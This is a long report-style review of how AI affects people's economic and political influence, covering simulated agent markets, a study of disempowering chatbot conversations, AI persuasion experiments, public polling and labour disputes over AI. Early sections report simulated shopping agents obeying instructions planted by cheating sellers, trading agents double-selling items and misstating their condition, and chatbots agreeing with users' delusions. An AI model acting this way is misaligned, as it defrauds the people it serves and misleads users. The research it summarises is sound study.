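When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the best agents came close to the highest possible total benefit. They did worse with an ordinary search, though the leading models still did better than always buying the dish wherever it was cheapest. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

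Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. This doesn't hurt customers if the offers are equally good, but it gives restaurants more reason to answer quickly than to cook well. Shoppers influence what firms produce partly by comparing offers, so if their agents stopped comparing, shoppers would lose some of that influence while spending as much as before.

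Some businesses in the simulation tried to trick the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. The fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the cheating business. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that someone with a weak agent could lose much more than a few dollars.

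*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which 100 agents could each buy and sell used goods, a setup closer to Project Deal. The goods and prices came from eBay data. Each market ran for 30 simulated days, then for another seven with 20 of the agents controlled by the model being tested. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. The platform recorded 15.4% of these sellers' agreed deals as complete even though the seller lacked the item or had exaggerated its condition.

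When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, that figure rose to 33.4%. Simulated earnings rose by about two-thirds, from $20 to $33 a week per agent, mostly from selling things the agents never had. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to haggle harder gained its owner nothing. The simulated platform made cheating easy because it didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer, and buyers couldn't sue. A real market with the same weaknesses would put pressure on honest people to let their agents cheat as well. Even without permission to cheat, an agent might sell its owner's bicycle twice, leaving her to deal with an unknown buyer.

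Agents may also change which sellers get the business. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated agents with human participants in an earlier experiment. In both, sellers knew more than buyers about what the buyers needed, as a car mechanic often does. The agents were generally more willing than people to take part, but their trade was much more concentrated. If real agents behaved this way, a few firms could gain market power without offering anything better.

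### What people hand over in conversation

Most people who use AI today ask it for advice or text rather than letting it trade for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often such conversations risk what they call situational disempowerment. In their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that

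1. her beliefs about it are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are not authentically her own, or
3. her actions go against her values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really hold that view, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

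Losing a skill counts as disempowerment in this sense only if she needs the skill for one of these three things. Having few options does not count, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is empowered. The definition therefore covers something quite different from influence over an economy. The two overlap in cases like the public comment, where officials who read it would get the wrong idea of what she wants.

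A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user. They had Claude grade this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three problems, so that nobody had to read users' private messages. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Typically, the chatbot enthusiastically agreed with a user's delusion. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

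The rates varied widely by subject. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to disempower users, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software development. Signs of actual harm were rare, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Although severe cases are rare, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

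In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. That makes sense, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that anything went wrong, unlike someone who regrets sending a message.

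A company that trained its models to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training and found that it did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also worked with Kulveit on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which suggests how small lapses in conversation could add up to a wider loss of influence. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. Suppose an advertising agency whose staff send out whatever a chatbot writes can undercut one whose staff think for themselves. The first agency wins the clients, and advertising gradually stops reflecting what anyone in the industry believes. Employment statistics would not show this change, because people would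 still hold all the jobs.

The idea is plausible, but the data don't test it, since they contain no information about firms or markets. The low rates in technical conversations are weak evidence against it, because much of the paid work people do with AI is technical.

The rates are also rough estimates. Claude graded its own conversations, and although over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, moderate and severe are only one level apart. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with disempowering potential rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the increase reflects changes in the models, different people leaving ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide.

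### Who wins an argument

An AI system can also influence politics by changing what voters want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

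| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Most of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. They let them choose the proposals, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations.

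The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

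In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI system or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. A campaign could partly avoid the fading by contacting people just before they vote, but it would have more trouble than the researchers did getting them to chat for 14 minutes, since the participants were paid volunteers. The experiments also measured opinions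 about policies, which can change without affecting how someone votes.

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich organisations could buy the best systems, or the companies that build them could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. The second danger would remain even if every campaign had access to the same systems. But cheap persuasion could also help a small charity or a residents' group that cannot afford professionals. Voters might also learn from AI, since Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that talking to it increased people's political knowledge as much as doing their own internet searches did.

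The experiments also bear on the argument that people have a say because others need them. Political parties need volunteers to contact voters, and volunteers who dislike a policy can stay at home, which gives them some influence beyond their own votes. A party that could use AI instead would have less reason to keep them happy. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, while an AI system could presumably hold one for pennies. The party would still need people's votes, and people may remain better at persuading friends or talking on a doorstep, which these experiments did not test. Even so, parties could be able to do without volunteers long before a state could do without soldiers.

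### Helping groups find common ground

AI can also help people work out what they agree on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement.

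Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system presents the ones that are predicted to have the broadest support. The members then criticise the leading statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

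The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Many also moved closer together in their views. The successful statements included points from the minority while respecting the majority's position. The team repeated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly demographically representative of Britain. However, the human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI would do better than a trained mediator.

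This arrangement gives people more control than Project Deal did, because they can reject a statement before it represents them. It could also help people be heard politically, since officials cannot read and reconcile thousands of individual opinions. But someone still has to choose the question and the AI system, and either choice could favour one side. A council could also ignore the group's statement.

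In a survey experiment in Germany, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was weaker among people with a favourable view of AI, so a council that used AI to help run its deliberations might hear mostly from residents who already trusted AI.

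## Surveys of what people know and want

Pollsters regularly ask thousands of people what they think about AI, whereas few people will ever take part in an online citizens' assembly. The answers show what people say they want, but not whether they would act on it or whether a government would listen. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that "AI" is a varied and shifting concept. When two people tell a pollster they are worried about AI, one may be thinking of a chatbot and the other of a self-driving lorry.

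### When people accept job losses

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

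The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work under different scenarios for jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed answers across the political spectrum, including among radical-right voters.

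The result suggests that people resent job losses less when their employers get rich from them, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps respondents thought that profitable firms would invest more or pay more tax, or that a loss that benefits nobody is the worst kind. Most people do not seem to object to automation as such. A government could win support for it by making sure that new jobs replaced the old ones, although this may be harder than the survey suggests. Respondents could take the new jobs for granted because they were part of the scenario, but a real worker would know only that the old job was going.

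Sacchi and Buzzelli date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one passage and to 2024–2025 in another. Either way, people answered before September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, so their answers are a baseline rather than a reaction to that debate.

### Who asked the question, and how

Many American polls on AI come from groups that want to regulate it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry opposed when he ran for Congress. According to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026), Bores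 wants the Democratic Party to agree on a position on AI.

If the question offered the choice that Gold describes, it was leading, since few people will side with billionaires against the public. We would also learn little from the answers about how respondents want the public to decide, because voters could act through Congress, a regulator or a referendum.

But polls sponsored by groups with a cause do not always get more alarming results. In the same month, the AP-NORC Center, an independent research centre, polled a random sample of 2,140 adults. It found that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 14 points more than in the poll for Bores's group, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

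Working Families Power, a campaign group allied with the left-wing Working Families Party, commissioned a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters in June 2026. According to The New Republic, voters counted as working-class based on their income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether they had anything to fall back on if they lost their job. The results therefore describe the people who would lose most if wages disappeared, rather than Americans in general. 73% of the voters were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62% worried about their own job or household income, or the jobs of people close to them.

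Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* adds that 79% supported rules to make companies share productivity gains with workers through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Another question, which was plainly leading, asked whether people agreed that AI should benefit workers instead of only adding to billionaires' fortunes and leaving everyone else afraid of unemployment. It is hard to disagree without seeming to favour the billionaires, yet only 73% agreed, fewer than supported the rules on sharing gains. This wording therefore doesn't seem to have produced the poll's high figures by itself, though it could have influenced answers to any later questions.

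Wording and answer options can change results by much more than sampling error, which was 2.9 percentage points in the AP-NORC poll. The following pairs of questions come from American polls in 2026:

| Subject | One way of asking | Another way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing AI | A bill to pause advanced AI until there are rules, and to ban superintelligence: 68% for, 25% against | Pause or continue developing more advanced models: 48% pause, 31% continue |
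| Which party would handle AI better | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Jobs | Concerned that AI will lead to job losses: 73% | AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates: 69% |

The 68% comes from a Data for Progress poll described in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and the 48% from a Politico poll described in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Part of the gap arises because more people took neither side in the Politico poll (21%) than in the Data for Progress poll (7%). Among people who took a side, support was 61% in the Politico poll and 73% in the Data for Progress poll, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. Under the bill, the pause would also end once a regulator had set rules, which may have reassured some people.

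Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a narrow Democratic lead on the question about parties. There is almost no lead in the AP-NORC results, where people could say that they trusted neither party. The answers about jobs, the second of which comes from a survey of workers reported by Fortune (2026), are compatible, because a bookkeeper can believe that AI could create more opportunities than it destroys and still expect to lose her own job.

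### Concern is not the same as priority

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). In March, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers had already called AI and copyright "a vote-moving issue", according to Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

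AI does not seem to have decided many votes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. AI also came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group, which had reason to hope for a higher ranking. Since the two sponsors come from opposite sides of politics, bias is unlikely to explain the low ranking.

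Politicians might ignore an opinion that most voters share if few people vote on the basis of it. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and 80,000 of them want stricter AI rules, but only 1% of voters choose a candidate on AI alone. If four-fifths of that 1% want stricter rules, the candidate who promises them gets 800 of these votes and the opponent gets 200. That 600-vote margin would matter only in a close race.

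However, a ranking may understate how much AI matters to voters. In the exit polls published by CBS News (2026), voters most often chose the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. A truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks might well choose the economy. An issue can also matter to nearly everyone without being the most common first choice. In the same polls, about nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor in their vote.

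How highly people rank an issue also matters less when they can vote on it separately. Large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Someone who ranks AI last of 13 issues can still vote against a data centre if it is on the local ballot, as a later section describes.

Similar caution applies to polls about campaign money. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports on a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for Guardrails Action, a group that supports strict AI regulation. About 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such money. AI companies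 would find it harder to turn wealth into political power if voters acted on these answers. To do so, however, voters would have to know who paid for a campaign and care more about that than about the candidate's position on issues such as taxes or immigration.

### Support for policies that somebody else pays for

Most of these polls describe the benefits of a policy without saying what it would cost the person answering. In the working-class poll, 84% supported free training or education for displaced workers, while 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI to fund payments to the unemployed. The tax was the least popular proposal, even though few respondents would have expected to pay it themselves.

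Bolder proposals can get similar support. In a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight, 69% favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. The article also gives objections, such as that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment. It could also reduce the value of shares people already own, including through their pensions. A poll that told respondents how much their own pension might lose would be a better test of their support.

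A question in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) has the same problem. Eighty percent of voters thought regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19% chose promoting innovation. But "innovation" is abstract, and some people might answer differently if the choice were between stricter testing of AI and getting a new cancer drug two years earlier.

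Experience with climate policy suggests that support for restricting AI could be much lower when polls name a price. When AP-NORC asked Americans in 2023 if they would support a carbon fee of $1 a month on their energy bills, only 38% said yes. People may be more willing to pay to protect their jobs than to protect the climate, but the polls on AI do not show whether they are. If countries that restrict AI grow more slowly, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, their voters would have to keep supporting the restrictions after the slower growth had begun to affect them.

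### What people know

Pollsters often ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, but the answers are a poor guide to whether people recognise AI when they use it. In a Greek survey from early 2026, 95% said they were familiar with AI and about 80% said they knew what it was, according to Insurance Daily's *Mπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* (2026). 9colonne's *Most Italians are concerned about jobs loss and misinformation from AI* describes an older survey, from when only 12% of Italians had used ChatGPT. Only 27% said they had used devices with AI, but almost all had used services that rely on it, such as social networks and online shops.

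In December 2022, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked American adults which everyday technologies, such as spam filters and product recommendations, used AI. Only 30% got all six questions right. About six in ten also said they had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. Public awareness has probably grown since then.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?* reports that around seven in ten adults or more in Australia, South Korea and the United States expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. People who knew more about AI were more likely to expect this, so the fear can't be dismissed as ignorance. It could still be wrong, because people who follow AI news closely also read more predictions of job losses.

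General surveys cannot easily measure whether people know when software has made a decision about them, because a graduate who doesn't know that software rejected her cannot report it. Surveys of firms avoid this problem. In a European Union survey, 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that does tasks such as setting shifts or assessing performance, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

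Governments lack information too. Social Europe's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* points out that evidence on AI use comes mostly from what people and businesses report about themselves, while AI companies hold more reliable records. A voter who wants to know how AI is changing her industry therefore probably can't learn it from her representative.

### How much control people feel they have

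Pew has also asked Americans how much control they feel they have over the use of AI in their lives. In results published in April 2025, about six in ten adults said they had little or none, and more than half wanted more control. Many of the AI experts in the same study also said they had little control, so knowing more about AI does not seem to be enough to make people feel in control of it. According to a compilation by the campaign group Public Citizen, about six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

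Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the panel described by Mills that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they were not angry about any specific use of AI.

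How much control people feel they have is an imperfect guide to how much they actually have. Volunteers in Anthropic's second-hand market rated their deals as fair whether or not they had the weaker agent, so people can be content with an arrangement that costs them money. They can also feel powerless when they still have a vote that could change something. Pew asked about people's own lives, so someone who can turn off the AI features on her phone might say she has control, although she has no influence over whether her employer replaces her.

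### Do people lack information, means or agreement?

Americans largely agree about what they want. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Slightly fewer than half considered competition with China that important, and Republicans were more likely to do so. Some evidence suggests agreement across countries too. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) found that citizens in six countries were much less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments.

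People disagree more about who should be in charge. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Part of this disagreement arose because people had to choose one answer. In May 2026, Fox News asked who should have a great deal of responsibility and let people name more than one group, and 54% named the industry and 51% the federal government. But the rules may be weaker if a majority wants AI companies to help regulate themselves than if it wants Congress to regulate them.

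Lack of information makes it harder for people to contest a particular decision, but it does not explain why a demand that eight in ten Americans share has so little effect on elections. To influence elections, they would need a way to act on that demand, such as a party they trusted on AI or a vote on that question alone. Information also does little for workers who cannot act on it. As Social Europe notes, telling workers about a new system shortly before it arrives gives them no real influence over it. A warehouse worker who learns on Friday that software will set her targets from Monday has no time to negotiate.

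## How workers have contested AI at work

Some workers have had more warning than that warehouse worker, and a union or a law that let them respond. Since 2023, film writers, actors, dockworkers, car workers and taxi drivers have all challenged their employers over AI or automation. Most worked for employers that could not easily manage without them. The taxi drivers lacked that leverage and relied on data protection law instead.

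### Scripts and synthetic actors in Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. AI was one factor, according to the guild's magazine, Written By. Writers feared that studios would use software to produce first drafts and then pay writers a lower fee to fix them. The writers had strong bargaining power because studios cannot film for long without new scripts and most experienced writers belonged to the guild.

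The contract that ended the strike requires studios to tell writers when material they are given came from AI, and bars studios from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) also lists the guild's right to challenge the use of writers' work to train AI. That right is limited because studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, so the studios are the ones who can sue an AI company for copying them. In December 2024 the guild was still urging studios to "come off the sidelines".

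The 2026 contract keeps the earlier terms and makes small additions. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the deal, including any payment to writers. The studio does not have to agree to pay. The two sides will also meet regularly about how studios use AI, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

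Writers gained so little on AI partly because they needed other things more. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) reports that their health plan had lost $122 million in two years. The deal brings it $321 million, mostly from studios. Work was also scarce. John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike "in the midst of this contraction". The contraction had weakened their position, whatever AI contributed to it. Meanwhile, the guild's own West Coast staff had been on strike for two months, partly because they too wanted protection from AI.

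Actors won a different kind of right in 2023. After a strike of about four months, studios agreed to get an actor's consent and pay fairly for a digital replica, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 배우 쓰려면 인간만큼 비용 내라…할리우드 노조, '틸리세' 부과 추진* (2026). But studios need nobody's consent to use a synthetic performer, which AI generates without copying any particular actor. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, therefore wanted studios to pay as much for a synthetic performer as for a human one. People called this proposal the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

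The studios refused but accepted a procedure instead, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. A producer who wants a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play must notify the union, bargain with it and prove that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value". If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

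A producer who wants a synthetic performer to fall from a burning tower might not be able to justify it on safety grounds alone. The producer has to show an advantage over both a live union member and a digital replica of one, and using a replica means paying somebody. The union expects the whole process to take about a month. That delay may deter producers more than the damages would, since they have to book crews and soundstages in advance.

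The contract does not define "significant additional value", though. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty deters studios, because they can't predict what an arbitrator will decide. But the union can't predict it either, and one lenient ruling could make the test much easier to pass. Studio sources told TheWrap that using synthetic performers was still hypothetical for them, so arbitrators probably haven't had to interpret the phrase yet.

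The closest public test came under a different contract in May 2025, when SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, over the use of AI in the video game *Fortnite* to reproduce James Earl Jones's voice as Darth Vader. Jones's family had consented, but the union complained that the company had replaced the work of living voice actors without bargaining first. An individual right to consent would not have addressed that complaint, because the only people entitled to consent had already agreed.

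Both Hollywood contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for the actors' contract, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and offered enough in return for the union to accept. American unions normally give up the right to strike while a contract is in force, so writers and actors will probably have to wait until 2030 to strike for better terms, though they can bring grievances in the meantime. Studios may need fewer writers and actors by then.

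### Docks and car factories

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have kept tighter control over machines. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks in June 2024 after finding that an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, was letting in trucks without union labour. The union said this violated the existing contract. That October, about 45,000 dockworkers held their first coast-wide strike since 1977. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a 62% raise over six years.

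The two sides settled the automation terms in January 2025. The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which work without human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree with the union on staffing and job protection. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030. The union enforces it at each port, as it did in Mobile.

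Automated terminals already operated in Rotterdam and Los Angeles, but replacing these workers with machines would have taken years, while importers were losing money within days and could send only some of their cargo through other ports. Politics also helped the strikers. President Biden declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike, and Donald Trump publicly backed the union on automation a month before taking office.

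In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers bring in machines in return for a $29 million fund for earlier retirement and guaranteed pay. Its 2008 contract gave employers the right to automate terminals, and some employers in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so. Trading away the right to resist automation can be sensible for current workers, but it leaves the next generation with less to bargain with.

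Hyundai's union in South Korea has tried to get a veto over robots before any arrive. In January 2026, the company presented Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would start using Atlas at its plant in Georgia in 2028. The union responded that not a single robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between workers and management. It could back this up by stopping some of Hyundai's largest production lines, which are in Ulsan. A South Korean law that took effect in March 2026 also lets unions strike over some business decisions that affect working conditions.

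But Hyundai plans to use the robots first in Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. If the Georgia plant does well, the company could expand it and make fewer cars in Ulsan without bringing a robot into a Korean factory. The Ulsan workers might then lose their jobs even though they kept their veto. Dockworkers are in a better position to resist automation, because a shop in New Jersey can't easily get its goods through a terminal in Korea.

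### Drivers who asked why the app had fired them

An app-based driver usually has little leverage in threatening to quit, because a company with thousands of drivers can easily replace one. Drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola instead brought cases in the Netherlands under data protection law. Most of the drivers were British, but the companies had their European data operations in Amsterdam. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported the cases.

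The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the review was little more than symbolic for some of the drivers, which entitled them to an explanation. In related rulings the same day, it ordered Uber and Ola to reveal more about how they used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work, and largely rejected the argument that this information was a trade secret.

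The drivers had won a right to information but not the return of their accounts, and Uber was slow to provide the information. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. In January 2024, after more than 170 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine, payable to the state, partly because Uber had made it unnecessarily difficult for drivers to see their data.

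Data can be useful to drivers as a group even when it doesn't help the driver who requested it. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their records from Uber. They reported in 2025 that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it introduced variable pricing. Uber disputed the figures. A driver could see her own earnings on each trip but could not have discovered this trend without many other drivers' records. Knowing about the trend did not give her a right to a larger share.

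### A European law that most countries did not pass in time

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would give app-based workers several of the rights these drivers had to fight for. It bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate people, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can contest significant decisions and ask a human to review them. The directive also bars platforms from tracking workers off duty or trying to predict whether they will join a union, and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or changing them substantially.

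The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to be classed as employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that for working relationships that existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. The change could help a courier more than any explanation of the algorithm, because employees can claim a minimum wage and sick pay.

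But EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

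Missing the deadline matters because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. A courier in Berlin can still use the data protection rules that helped the Uber drivers, since those apply throughout the EU without national legislation, but she can't yet use the new presumption against a platform. The European Commission can take Germany to court over the delay, but this is slow. In 2025, EU judges fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, for failing to pass whistleblower protections that had been due in December 2021.

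Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, said the missed deadline was not especially surprising in countries with recent or upcoming elections, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). She was more worried about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protection for other workers. Employers' groups have also asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

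Even a law passed on time may take years to change what companies do. Spain has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders are employees, but the delivery company Glovo did not announce that it would employ its Spanish riders until December 2024, after large fines. Countries also have considerable freedom in enforcing the directive. Poland's draft would let its labour inspectorate start a case itself, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). A courier afraid of losing her account would then not have to complain herself.

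### California's rule against firing by software

In September 2026, California passed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers employees in most industries but not app-based contractors. An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based on an automated system alone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person has to check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If the evidence doesn't support the result, the employer can't use it.

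Suppose a warehouse fires a packer because software ranked her as the slowest on her shift. She should receive a separate notice saying that the decision relied primarily on software and that a person confirmed it, with the name of someone to contact. She can ask for a description of her data, which might show that the software counted an hour she spent helping an injured colleague as idle time. The law doesn't give her a right to appeal inside the company, though the notice could help her bring another claim, such as discrimination.

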